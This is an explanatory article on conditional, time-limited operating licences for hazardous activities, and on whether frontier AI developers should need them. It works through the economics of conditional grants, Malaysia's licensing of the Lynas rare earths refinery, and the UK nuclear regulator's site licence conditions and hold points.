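# Conditional, time-limited and independently reviewed operating licences for hazardous activities, and their use for frontier AI developers

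## What is a conditional operating licence?

An operating licence is the permission a named operator needs from a regulator to carry out a hazardous activity. Governments require such permissions, under various names, in power generation, air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. A conditional operating licence sets duties and limits for the operator, has an end date or a fixed review date, and requires checks by people outside the operator's management. It lets an activity begin before anyone can be sure it is safe, but the regulator can still tighten the terms or stop the work. Since 2023 researchers have debated whether the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems should need one.

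*Permissioning and licensing*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a licence as authorisation for work "which would otherwise be unlawful". The work is banned by default, and the licence lifts the ban for one operator, the licensee, who is then responsible for compliance. HSE uses the wider term "permissioning regime" for any arrangement under which work can start or continue only with the regulator's agreement. For example, an offshore oil operator needs HSE to accept its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. This acceptance works much like a licence, though it isn't called one.

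### Other ways to control a hazard

Most hazardous activities need less control than a licence imposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body that writes safety standards for nuclear work, grades the forms of control by risk. The lightest is notification, a document in which someone tells the regulator what they intend to do. It is enough where the expected radiation exposure is a small fraction of the legal limit and any other harm is negligible. Registration covers low or moderate risks, and the operator must submit a safety assessment. Licensing is for complex activities with significant risks. Both registration and licensing can carry conditions, but a licence requires the operator to prove more beforehand and sets stricter limits.

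Product certification also requires approval in advance, but the approval is for a product to be sold. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating AI models the way aircraft are certified, calls this approach approval regulation. A firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator is satisfied, based on experiments on the product, that it is safe. American law on new drugs is an example of where this works well. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

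One laboratory test would have exposed that flaw in every bottle made to the same recipe. An activity that a particular operator runs for years is harder to judge with a test, since even a well-designed reactor is dangerous if it is run carelessly. The IAEA therefore wants the regulator to confirm that an applicant has the organisation, money and competent managers to run the facility, and to decide whether a new owner may take over responsibility for it. An operating licence is mainly a judgement about an operator and what it does, whereas a certificate is mainly a judgement about a product. The two methods do overlap in practice. For example, the scheme in *Certified Safe* adds safety duties after a model's release.

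Under liability, an operator may start without permission but must pay damages if it harms someone. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: what the authorities and the private parties each know about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to administer. The second and third favour regulating severe hazards, because a company can lose no more than it owns, and victims who fall ill twenty years after exposure may never find out whom to sue.

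Operators usually know more about their own risks than officials do, which is a difficulty for licensing. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) treated the regulator's ignorance as the central weakness of regulation, because a regulator who misjudges the risk will demand the wrong precautions. In the same model, operators who are subject only to liability take too little care if they might escape suit or be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell concluded that society generally does better to use both regulation and liability.

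How far a licence should protect its holder in court is disputed. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that because courts make mistakes, unpredictable lawsuits deter firms from useful activities. They conclude that society can benefit from gathering information about risk in advance, using it to set standards, and letting compliance reduce penalties or even rule out liability. This is attractive when the advance information is good, but for a new kind of hazard it seldom is. If the standard was badly chosen, a company that met it would be protected from liability, and the people it harmed would have no remedy. Under the IAEA's standards, by contrast, compliance does not relieve the operator of its prime responsibility for safety, which continues even after an authorisation has expired or the regulator has revoked it.

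### Conditions, review dates and independent reviewers

A licence condition is a duty or limit written into a licence. A licensee that breaches one risks penalties, temporary withdrawal of the licence (suspension) or permanent withdrawal (revocation). The IAEA's draft *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026) describes conditions as legally binding requirements, specific to one licence, that supplement the general rules or make them more precise. Conditions can cover technical limits, staffing, insurance and emergency plans. British nuclear site licences carry 36 standard conditions. A change to the conditions while the licence is in force is called a variation.

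Conditions partly address Shavell's problem of the ignorant regulator. Under a general rule, officials must work out for themselves what level of care to demand, whereas a licence applicant must submit what the IAEA calls "an adequate demonstration of safety" before it can legally operate. Gaps in the evidence therefore count against the applicant, which is best placed to fill them. The regulator can also make the applicant's own documents part of the licence. If a company's safety case assumes that emissions will stay below a certain level, that level can become a legal limit, which gives the company a reason not to promise more than it can deliver. These measures do not help with dangers that the company has missed or has not disclosed.

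Conditions also take effect before any harm occurs, which matters most when money cannot make up for the loss, as when people die. One such condition is the hold point, a stage that the licensee may not pass until the regulator has agreed in writing. For example, a completed plant with trained staff might have to stand idle until the regulator has seen the results of the commissioning tests. The delay is expensive for the licensee, but the hold point allows faults to be found before they hurt anyone.

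The argument for time limits is that some evidence does not exist until the activity is under way. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models this problem in two periods. The regulator learns more about an activity's effects on others only after a private party has undertaken it, when undoing it is costly. The regulator therefore cannot obtain this evidence by withholding approval, and would ignore it by deciding everything at the outset.

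A licence can set a date for reassessment in several ways. The IAEA draft allows licences that run for a set time (10 or 40 years, for example), licences that cover one stage, such as construction, and indefinite licences that last until the regulator ends them. An indefinite licence can still require a periodic safety review, a full reassessment of the activity's safety at fixed intervals. An operator whose licence expires must get permission again or stop, whereas under an indefinite licence the regulator has to act against a business that is already operating if a review turns out badly.

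However, an operator who fears that the regulator will reopen the decision in five years and change its mind may refuse to invest in equipment that lasts for thirty, including safety equipment. Ottaviani and Wickelgren therefore asked whether a regulator should reopen a decision at all, and worked out when it should commit in advance not to.

How strict the first decision should be also depends on what can happen afterwards. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation as ways to govern a risky activity, and finds that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it. In its model, a party first pays for tests and then decides whether to adopt the activity. Learning can continue after adoption, and the activity is withdrawn once enough bad news has built up. This is a fair description of a drug whose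 side effects appear patient by patient, but a poor one of a dam, because the first sign of a problem may be a flood.

The last feature is the independent reviewer, a person or body outside the licensee's management that checks its safety claims. Regulators seldom have the staff to repeat a licensee's analysis, and the licensee has an interest in interpreting its own data favourably. A reviewer with the right expertise reduces the original problem, which is that the regulator knows less than the licensee. It matters a great deal who appoints the reviewer. In the IAEA draft, the licensee carries out the safety reviews, arranges their independent verification and sends the results to the regulator, which may suspend the licence. The standard conditions in the *Licence condition handbook* (2017), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), similarly let the licensee appoint its own nuclear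 safety committee, but at least one member must be independent of the licensee's operation and the regulator can reject any member. A government can instead appoint the reviewers itself, which prevents the licensee from choosing them, but the government has its own interest in the result.

### A worked example

A regulator may prefer a conditional grant to a plain yes or no, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that an activity is worth 100 to society if all goes well, but has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that will cause harm of 3,000 if undetected. The regulator could attach conditions (monitoring, a hold point and an outside review) that cost 20 in total and catch 80% of flaws in time to prevent the harm.

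| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | nothing gained, nothing lost | 0 |
| Grant without conditions | 100 − (5% × 3,000) | −50 |
| Grant with conditions | 100 − 20 − (5% × 20% × 3,000) | +50 |

If the regulator could only approve the activity without conditions or refuse it, it should refuse, and society would lose an activity that is harmless in 19 cases out of 20. Attaching conditions changes the expected result from a loss of 50 to a gain of 50.

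The expected value of the conditional grant depends on the catch rate, *c*, which is the share of flaws that the conditions catch in time. That value is 100 − 20 − 150 × (1 − *c*), or 150*c* − 70. The break-even catch rate is therefore 70/150, or about 47%, and the regulator should refuse if the rate is lower.

If the conditions catch between 13% and 47% of flaws, a conditional licence is better for society than an unconditional one but worse than a refusal. Conditions that catch 30% of flaws, for example, cut the expected loss from 50 to 25, including their own cost of 20, but a refusal would avoid that loss. A regulator that compares the conditional licence only with an unconditional one will therefore approve an activity it should refuse.

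In the same example, the operator may not take these precautions unprompted. Suppose that it receives the whole benefit of 100, that it can pay damages only up to its assets of 400, and that the victims always sue and win. Its expected damages are then 5% of 400, or 20, and the activity appears to be worth 80 to it. The precautions would reduce its expected damages by 16 but cost 20, so on financial grounds alone it would not take them, even though they would avert expected harm of 120 to society.

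The example generously assumes that the company can repair a flaw, once caught, at no further cost. If the discovery instead ended the activity and eliminated its value, the break-even rate would rise slightly, to about 48%. A mistake about the chance of a flaw matters more. If that chance is 10%, the break-even rate is 73%, and conditions that catch 80% of flaws yield only 20.

The case for a conditional licence depends most on the assumption that the harm is bounded. If the harm is 3,000, the conditions need to catch only 47% of flaws. At 30,000 they must catch about 95%, and at 300,000 about 99.5%. If no upper limit can be put on the harm, no catch rate below 100% justifies granting the licence, and by this calculation there is no longer a case for choosing a conditional licence over a refusal.

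### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It trains a model on a large and varied body of text and other data, then offers it to the public as a chatbot or to other businesses as a component for their products. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out an early and detailed case for licensing these companies in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons for regulation: dangerous abilities can emerge in a model without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release. Because penalties after the fact might come too late, they considered requiring a licence for wide deployment.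 They also considered one for development, because a model can be stolen before its release and because developers use models inside the company before releasing them, or without ever doing so, which is known as internal deployment. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only where other methods looked inadequate. They warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology and burden new entrants. They also reported that the field had no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities, so a regulator in 2023 could not have known whether the catch rate for AI models was nearer to 80% or to 30%.

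## How has the Lynas rare earths plant in Malaysia been licensed since 2012?

The Australian company Lynas Rare Earths has run a refinery at Gebeng, in the Malaysian state of Pahang, since 2012. Malaysia has licensed the plant seven times, for terms of between six months and ten years. Most of the argument over those licences has been about the weakly radioactive residue from the refining. The plant has been subject to conditions, time limits and outside review from the start, so its history shows how the three have worked together over 14 years.

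### Thorium and the 1 becquerel threshold

Rare earths are 17 materials that manufacturers use in electric vehicles, weapons, mobile phones and camera lenses. Lynas mines its ore at Mt Weld in Western Australia, concentrates it there and ships the concentrate to its refinery in Gebeng. Workers there heat the concentrate with sulfuric acid to break up the mineral (cracking), then dissolve the rare earths in water (leaching). Later stages separate the rare earths from one another.

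The ore also contains thorium, a naturally occurring radioactive metal. The thorium stays with the solids that do not dissolve, in what the industry calls water leach purification (WLP) residue. The IAEA's *Report of the International Review Mission* (2011) projected 32,000 tonnes of this residue, by dry weight, in the first year, with a thorium content of about 6 becquerels per gram (Bq/g). One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

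Under the IAEA's standards, material at or below 1 becquerel per gram (Bq/g) does not count as radioactive for regulatory purposes. This figure is roughly the top of the range in normal rocks and soil, rounded to the nearest power of ten, and was not derived from a radiation dose. A later check, described in the IAEA's *Report of the International Post-Review Mission* (2014), found that someone living next to a large deposit of residue would receive well under 1 millisievert (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year for each Bq/g in it. Malaysia's limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year, so a deposit at 1 Bq/g is no concern, but whether one at 6 Bq/g would exceed the limit depends on the site.

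Regulators can exempt material between 1 and 10 Bq/g if nobody's dose exceeds 1 mSv a year. The 2011 team expected some workers at Gebeng to receive more than that, so Lynas needed a licence.

### Seven licences

Lynas called its 2023 licence its sixth, according to Mining Weekly's *Lynas hoping to appeal licence conditions*. That count implies a renewal between 2014 and 2019, and the expiry dates on either side suggest it took place in September 2016.

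| Licence | Term | Main requirements for radioactive material |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 (temporary) | 2 years | Arrange permanent disposal of the residue within ten months |
| September 2014 (full operating stage) | 2 years | Follow a long-term waste plan, which still had no disposal site |
| September 2016 | 3 years | Recycle the residue; failing that, store it permanently; failing that, export it |
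| August 2019 | 6 months | Provide a disposal facility or find a country to take the residue; move cracking and leaching abroad within four years |
| March 2020 | 3 years | Start on the disposal facility within a year; import no radioactive raw material after July 2023 |
| March 2023 | 3 years | As in 2020, until the regulator replaced the import ban in October 2023 |
| March 2026 | 10 years, with a review after 5 | Produce no radioactive residue after March 2031; build no further disposal facility |

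### The temporary and full licences

Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Board (AELB) licensed plants of this kind in five stages, from siting to decommissioning. Lynas was at the second stage, construction, when the Malaysian government asked the IAEA for an outside review in May 2011. The IAEA chose the review team, which found no breach of international radiation standards but made 11 recommendations, several of them about the end of the plant's life. The team recommended that, before operations began, Lynas submit a plan for the WLP residue, supported by a safety case that covered the possibility of the temporary store at the plant becoming permanent. It also recommended that the AELB set up a fund for the eventual clean-up and that the government ensure the AELB had enough staff, money and independence. Malaysian law allows the minister to give the board directions on policy, and ministers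 later announced most of the important decisions about Lynas.

The AELB returned Lynas's first application as incomplete. It approved a second in January 2012 but did not issue the temporary licence until September. The licence let the plant start before it had a permanent disposal site for its waste. Oeko-Institut's *Critical Assessment LAMP plant Lynas* (2013), a German review commissioned by the campaign group Save Malaysia Stop Lynas, called the ten months allowed for arranging disposal "highly unrealistic". Those ten months, counted from the January approval, had already passed without a site. The institute wanted the plant to produce no waste until the disposal facility existed, which amounts to a hold point.

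The AELB instead granted the full operating licence in September 2014, for two years. The IAEA sent a second team the next month, again at the government's request. The highest dose the team reported for a member of the public was 0.0131 mSv a year, less than 1.5% of the limit. That figure came from Lynas's own assessment, although AELB staff stationed at the plant routinely checked the company's monitoring data. Workers received an average dose of 0.021 mSv in 2013, against a limit of 20 mSv, and only two had recorded doses above 1 mSv.

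The waste arrangements were worse. Lynas still had no clear site for disposal. It had pledged US$50 million towards the clean-up, but the estimate seemed to be based largely on one similar project, and the IAEA team could not judge whether the money would be enough. The safety case also left out the scenario in which the temporary store becomes permanent, which the 2011 team had said it "must include". Lynas attributed the omission to the AELB's land-use rules. The IAEA nevertheless announced that Malaysia had implemented all of the 2011 recommendations, a more favourable account than its own team's report gave.

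The reviewers disagreed less than the public argument suggested. The Oeko-Institut was working for the plant's opponents, but it too found the risk from radon, the radioactive gas that the plant releases, to be negligible. It objected to the handling of the waste and to acid and dust emissions. It said that the waste store's lining, 1 mm of plastic over a single 30 cm layer of clay, would leak into groundwater even in normal operation, and that good practice required 2.5 mm of plastic and at least two layers of clay. The 2014 IAEA team counted the store's double barrier and leak detectors as good practice, but also said that Lynas had not properly considered groundwater. The evidence on radiation from day-to-day running was therefore reassuring regardless of who had paid for it, but nobody had a settled answer on what would happen to the residue over decades.

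### The 2018 review committee

A new Malaysian government took office in 2018 and ordered another review. Fuziah Salleh, a member of parliament who had long opposed the plant, told Malay Mail (2018) in September that she would chair it. Mining Weekly's *Lynas still waiting on clarity* reported that the list of members released in October included neither her nor Wong Tack, another opponent in parliament. The cabinet had settled on a committee of six specialists with six weeks to work. Wong Tack later asked the government what experience the six had with radioactive material. The written reply, published by the Dewan Rakyat (2020), the lower house of parliament, listed posts in environmental research, public health and occupational safety, but none specifically in radiation or radioactive waste.

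Government officials told the committee that the plant met its requirements, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Lynas operations satisfy all criteria, say officials* (2018). Mining Weekly's *Australia’s Lynas tumbles on new Malaysia conditions* reported that the committee found the operations low-risk and lawful. The committee recommended that Lynas choose a site for a permanent disposal facility before its next licence renewal, and prepare to export the residue if it could not find a site or get one approved.

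The environment ministry (MESTECC) went further in its *Decision of the Ministry Based on the Executive Review Committee Report* (2018), issued on 4 December, which made removal of the WLP residue from Malaysia a precondition for renewing the licence. Six years of operation had left 451,564 tonnes of the residue, measured at 6.2 Bq/g, in an open landfill. Other companies stored far less for far shorter periods. The ministry feared a major flood could reach the heap and said the risk would rise as the heap grew. It had no confidence in Lynas's plan to turn residue into a soil conditioner, because the committee had found the trials too short to show the product was safe. It also noted that Lynas had promised in writing in 2012 to remove the residue if necessary.

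Lynas (2018) replied in a paid open letter that this was "policy based on politics, not policy based on science". Its licence already ranked the options (recycling, then permanent storage, then export), and the committee had followed that ranking. The regulator held more than US$34 million from Lynas towards a disposal facility. The company also said that the ministry had promised a cabinet discussion of the report before any decision, and that other industries with similar residues faced no such demand.

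Lynas was right that the ministry had departed from its committee's advice, but that did not make the decision unscientific. A finding that the plant exposes its neighbours to very little radiation does not settle whether Malaysia should keep the waste permanently, and the IAEA had said in 2011 that governments must themselves weigh an activity's benefits against its risks. The committee itself had accepted export as a fallback, and after six years there was still no disposal facility. The timing was the weaker part of the ministry's decision. Lynas understood that it had nine months, until 2 September 2019, to export some 450,000 tonnes of radioactive solids, and it had not yet found a country to take them.

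### The ban on radioactive raw material

The government dropped the ministry's demand at the next renewal. Mining Weekly's *Lynas gets renewed operating licence* reports that the six-month licence of August 2019 let Lynas either provide a permanent disposal facility or obtain another country's consent to take the residue. The government added a condition that Lynas move cracking and leaching out of Malaysia within four years, so that thorium would no longer enter the country in the concentrate. Until the plant abroad started up, Lynas would pay the government 0.5% of its annual gross sales as security, a share it had previously spent on research.

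In March 2020 the AELB set a deadline for meeting the condition. Engineering News' *Lynas gets three-year licence extension* reported that a cracking and leaching plant outside Malaysia had to be working before July 2023, and that Lynas could not import radioactive raw material after that. The regulator kept the financial deposit. It loosened the deadline for the disposal facility, giving Lynas a year to begin the process of developing one.

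The ban affected where Lynas invested. The company went ahead with a plant at Kalgoorlie in Western Australia, and the *Decision Report* by the state's Department of Water and Environmental Regulation called the project "time critical" because of the commitment to Malaysia. But the plant was not yet operating in February 2023, five months before the deadline, when the AELB renewed the Malaysian licence for three years and kept the ban.

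Lynas had asked the AELB to drop the ban and now appealed to the science minister, Chang Lih Kang. It argued that the ban departed greatly from the terms on which it had invested, that no scientific review had recommended it, and that none of the four licences before 2020 had contained such conditions. Those licences did not ban the imports, but the 2019 licence had already required Lynas to move cracking and leaching out of the country.

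The ministry heard the appeal in private in April 2023. In May the minister postponed the ban until January 2024, as Mining Weekly's *Lynas' Malaysian operating licence extended until 2024* reported, and rejected the rest of the appeal. He described the extension as final, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Lynas files for judicial review of operating licence conditions*, and Lynas applied to the High Court in Kuala Lumpur for judicial review.

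The final extension lasted less than six months. On 23 October 2023 the AELB decided that Lynas could keep importing the concentrate and processing it at Gebeng. It replaced the ban with a requirement to bring the residue's radioactivity below 1 Bq/g through a research programme led by Malaysian experts. The board said it did this because preliminary laboratory work had shown that thorium could be extracted from the residue (The Sun, 2023).

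Lynas could have complied with the ban by using a conventional process in another country, but this variation replaced the ban with a duty that depended on a treatment nobody had shown to work on an industrial scale. The regulator gave up the more certain remedy based on early results, although those results were at least relevant to the hazard.

### The ten-year licence and the disposal facility

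The March 2026 licence runs to 3 March 2036, with a review after five years. Its main condition is that Lynas must stop producing radioactive residue by 2031. Lynas must treat any residue produced before then, by extracting the thorium or by another approved method, until its radioactivity is below 1 Bq/g. In Malay Mail's *‘Not an act of betrayal’* (2026), Chang promised that Malaysia would allow no further disposal facility for such waste.

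Lynas would have to remove about 84% of the residue's radioactivity to bring it from 6.2 Bq/g down to the 1 Bq/g limit. Because the limit is a concentration, Lynas could also meet it by mixing each tonne of residue with a little over five tonnes of clean material, without removing any thorium. Lynas has looked at similar ways to use the residue, including as a concrete additive, while the Oeko-Institut wanted Malaysia to ban any release of the residue in diluted form. Whether Lynas has to remove the thorium therefore depends largely on which "other approved" methods the regulator accepts.

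The older residue is going into the permanent disposal facility that Lynas was first supposed to arrange in 2012. In March 2026 the minister said the facility was 75% complete and would be finished by the end of the year. It was 79% complete by 31 October, according to The Star's *Lynas permanent disposal facility nearly 80% done, monitored by Atomic Energy Dept* (2026). Construction had advanced four percentage points in eight months, with 21 left to complete in two. By then Lynas had moved 1.46 million tonnes of residue into the facility.

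The minister told parliament in October 2026 that a total of 1.467 million tonnes had been produced, according to Malaysiakini's Chinese-language report *莱纳斯永久废料槽工程进度达77%，145万公吨移入*. If that figure and the 2018 one both include water, the stock has more than tripled since the ministry said that it would not allow unlimited accumulation. The minister also said that radiation at the facility's perimeter was below 20 mSv a year, the limit for radiation workers. The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, and his figure does not show that radiation at the perimeter is below that.

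Environmental groups have long demanded that Lynas export the waste. They have in mind Malaysia's only other rare earths refinery, which, according to the news agency AP, closed in 1992 after protests and claims that it had caused birth defects and leukaemia, and became one of Asia's largest radioactive clean-up sites. In AFP's *Malaysia renews Lynas licence despite waste concerns* (2026), Greenpeace Malaysia objected that the government had granted a long licence before dealing with the waste already there, which risked "normalising regulatory leniency". It asked for independent scientific checks, monitoring data published in real time and specific targets. Nair's column *M'sia's devastation creep* (2026) called the licence a "radioactive stain" on Malaysian governance. Qarrem Kassim, an analyst at a Malaysian policy institute, told AFP that the government had tightened the conditions substantially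 but that the terms for the next five years were a compromise.

### Deadlines for a plant that other countries need

The Gebeng plant is the largest commercial source of separated rare earths outside China, which has a near monopoly on supply. Lynas has said that it could meet almost a third of demand outside China. Australian Mining's *Lynas locks in Malaysian future amid profit surge* (2026) reported that the company's half-year profit rose from A$5.9 million to A$80.2 million. By July, a group of Malaysian parliamentarians was examining the company's agreement to supply the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Lynas' Pentagon rare earth supply deal draws Malaysia scrutiny* (2026).

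The minister named Malaysia's strategic interests among the grounds for the 2026 renewal. In 2023 the government gave a technical reason for lifting the import ban, and nothing on record proves that strategic value was decisive. But the deadlines for Lynas to find a disposal site, export the residue and stop importing thorium all passed or were dropped while the plant kept running. The government could have enforced any of them only by closing part or all of the refinery, which became more expensive as the refinery became more valuable.

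Officials have been more willing to refuse something new. *DOE rejects Lynas EIA for Gebeng plant expansion* (Morden, 2026) reports that the Environment Department rejected the impact assessment for an expansion of the plant in June 2026. The department gave no reason, so the decision may have had nothing to do with the residue. Still, refusing an expansion is easier for a government than stopping production that customers already depend on.

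The 2031 deadline will be harder to enforce than the earlier ones in one respect, because Lynas will still have five years left on its licence, whereas its earlier licences came up for renewal every few years. The technology may not be ready by then either. Chang told AP that taking a treatment from the laboratory to industrial scale typically takes seven to ten years. It would then be ready between 2030 and 2033 if the count starts from the 2023 laboratory results, or in 2033 at the earliest if it starts from the new licence. The minister told parliament that the regulator may suspend or revoke the licence if Lynas is still producing radioactive residue after March 2031, and he mentioned no smaller penalty.

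## What conditions do regulators attach, and how do they enforce them?

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, can take narrower action than suspending or revoking a licence, which is what Malaysia has threatened to do to Lynas. It can delay a single job, block changes to a document or shut down one machine. Most of these powers come from the 36 conditions it normally attaches to a nuclear site licence. The same conditions apply to power stations, submarine dockyards and a company that treats radioactive waste.

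### What conditions control

The table sorts some of ONR's standard conditions by what they control.

| What the condition controls | Examples (with condition number) |
|---|---|
| Physical limits | Keep every operation within the limits identified in the safety case (23); keep stored waste within ONR's limits on quantity, type and form (32) |
| Procedures | Follow written instructions for any operation that may affect safety (24); maintain the plant at set intervals (28) |
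| Staff and organisation | Use only suitably qualified and experienced people (12); control any reorganisation that may affect safety (36) |
| Stages of work | Bring new plant into use step by step (21); modify it step by step (22); dismantle it step by step (35) |
| Reporting | Notify, record and investigate incidents (7); send ONR the safety committee's minutes within 14 days (13) |
| Money | Keep enough money and people to run the site safely (36) |

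Condition 23 requires the licensee to write a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits that keep it safe, such as a maximum temperature. The licensee must then stay within these limits, called operating rules, at all times. Because the condition specifies no numbers, it can produce different limits for a reactor and a waste store. But a licensee that misunderstands its plant may set the wrong limits and still comply fully with them.

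Condition 36 covers the licensee's organisation, because cutting a maintenance team by a third may make a plant more dangerous even if the equipment stays the same. The licensee must classify reorganisations by their safety significance, as it does engineering changes, and ONR can order it to halt a reorganisation.

ONR also examines the applicant's organisation before granting a licence. Cárdenas Lopez (2019), in *Moving from tenant to nuclear licence holder on a GB Nuclear Licensed Site*, described how this affected Tradebe Inutec, the waste treatment company where she was a director. The company had to show that it could act independently of its parent, so it changed its board so that executive and independent directors outnumbered the non-executives.

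Condition 35 requires plans for decommissioning (dismantling the plant and cleaning up), but the standard conditions do not set up a clean-up fund like the deposit Malaysia took from Lynas. Ministers deal with much of the money separately. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide for applicants, they approve the operator's funded decommissioning programme, where one is needed, and its cover for compensation claims. ONR has no authority over that cover and only confirms that it is in place.

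### How a general condition becomes enforceable

Many of the conditions require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for something, such as training or emergencies. That wording alone would be hard to enforce, because ONR and the licensee could disagree about what is adequate. ONR can settle such disagreements with six powers written into the conditions: specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. Inspectors call these primary powers, according to ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023). A licensee that does not comply when ONR uses one commits an offence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965.

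ONR can specify which parts of its arrangements a licensee must submit for approval. Once ONR has approved them, the licensee may not alter them without further approval. For example, ONR's *Approval of Sellafield Ltd’s arrangements for key decommissioning milestones under LC35(4)* (2026) recommended approving an internal how-to guide at the Sellafield nuclear site called "How do I produce and maintain Key Decommissioning Milestones?"

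A consent lets the licensee take a step it could not otherwise take, such as restarting a reactor. A direction is an order, such as to halt a modification or begin decommissioning. An agreement can relax a requirement, for example by temporarily suspending an operating rule or allowing a longer gap between maintenance checks. A notification can change what the licensee must do. For instance, if ONR notifies a licensee that a supervisor is unfit, that person must stop supervising.

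The broadest of these powers is in condition 31. ONR may direct the licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site within a period that ONR chooses, and the licensee may not restart it without ONR's consent. The wording does not require ONR to show that anyone has broken a rule.

ONR has found its primary powers too rigid for much of its everyday work, so it also uses what it calls derived powers. These come from the licensee's own arrangements, in which the company undertakes to wait for ONR's permission before certain activities. For minor hold points, ONR can give that permission by email or in the minutes of a meeting. Derived powers have no basis in statute, but if a company ignores one, ONR can fall back on its primary powers.

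### A modification, from proposal to consent

Suppose that a licensee wants to replace the cooling pumps in a reactor with a new design. Under condition 22 and ONR's guidance, the change would go through these steps:

1. The licensee classifies the change by its safety significance and divides it into stages, such as fitting one pump, testing it and fitting the rest.
2. It writes a safety case and puts it through its own internal reviewers. A significant change goes to the nuclear safety committee, and if the licensee intends to reject the committee's advice it must tell ONR why.
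3. ONR's lead inspector, who has already discussed the plan with the company, decides whether it needs a hold point. The inspector considers the hazard, the novelty and complexity of the change, the safety margins, how far safety depends on people acting correctly, and the site's regulatory history.
4. If a formal hold point is needed, ONR specifies that the licensee may not start, or may not move from one stage to the next, without consent.
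5. The licensee submits its safety case once its highest internal committee has passed it. ONR avoids commenting on drafts, so that its inspectors do not end up judging their own suggestions. It typically allows three months for the whole decision.
6. Specialist inspectors assess the case and may visit the site to check that staff and equipment are ready.
7. The lead inspector sets out the decision in a report, another inspector checks it, and a director signs the consent. The licensee can then fit the first pump.

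If the work goes wrong, ONR can direct the company to halt it, and the company then needs ONR's consent to resume. For unusually contentious decisions, ONR asks at least two senior colleagues for written views, which they may not discuss with each other until all have replied.

Regulators approve many modifications through a less formal process than consent. In a case at the Devonport naval dockyard, ONR (2025) recommended an agreement under the licensee's own arrangements instead of a formal consent. Its inspectors judged that the outstanding points did not undermine the safety case and that the company could deal with them afterwards. Work can therefore start after a hold point while some questions are still open.

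The process also depends on the licensee classifying each change correctly in the first step. ONR's guidance warns inspectors that a licensee may put a change in too low a category, or split a large project into small changes that each look minor. Harmless early work may also rule out a safer design later. The guidance therefore suggests that inspectors sample some low-category changes, but a misclassified change that they do not sample can go ahead without a hold point.

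### Building a power station in stages

The same method can apply to a whole power station. ONR treats conditions 19 to 22 and 35 as one framework for controlling change, from construction through to decommissioning. The site licence comes first and permits little. When ONR licensed Sizewell C, a new nuclear power station in Suffolk, it said that the licence did not permit nuclear-related construction to begin. ONR had held back the licence in 2022 over the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land.

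ONR's guide for applicants lists the stages at which ONR usually sets hold points, including before workers place the first concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, before nuclear fuel arrives on site, and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. The licensee typically has to submit a new or updated safety case at each hold point. Under condition 21, it also may not begin normal operation of the plant until it has considered the results of the commissioning tests.

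The first of these hold points applies to concrete, even though concrete is not radioactive, because design flaws are much cheaper to fix before construction. British law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing the cost of a further precaution against the benefit. A company that had already built a wall in the wrong place could argue, perhaps correctly, that moving it would cost more than the reduced risk was worth. ONR checks the design before construction so that the company can't create that excuse.

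Each stage exposes the public to more danger than the last, but the regulator sees more evidence before allowing it. The regulator also comes under more pressure to consent at later hold points, because the licensee has spent more money by then. Refusing consent for the first concrete would delay a project, whereas refusing consent for the first chain reaction would leave a finished power station idle.

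### Prescriptive and goal-setting conditions

A prescriptive condition specifies what the licensee must do. Condition 13, for example, requires at least seven people on the nuclear safety committee and at least five at each meeting. A requirement for the 2.5 mm liner that the Oeko-Institut wanted under Lynas's waste would also be prescriptive. A goal-setting condition specifies a result and leaves the licensee to choose the means and show that they are good enough, usually in a safety case. Most of ONR's conditions are goal-setting.

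Anyone can check a prescriptive condition by counting committee members or measuring plastic. But a licensee can comply fully and still be unsafe if the regulator chose the wrong measure or had a different kind of plant in mind. For example, a committee can have the required seven members and still approve every proposal it receives.

Goal-setting conditions adapt better to unusual plants, but they need a capable licensee and a regulator expert enough to judge its argument. They also make it hard to know in advance what the regulator will accept. Tradebe Inutec found it a major challenge to work out what ONR expected of a low-hazard site rather than a new power station. Its application took up many hundreds of days of ONR's time. The process began in earnest in 2014 and was supposed to take two years, but the company did not get its licence until 2019, partly because of delays in buying the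 land.

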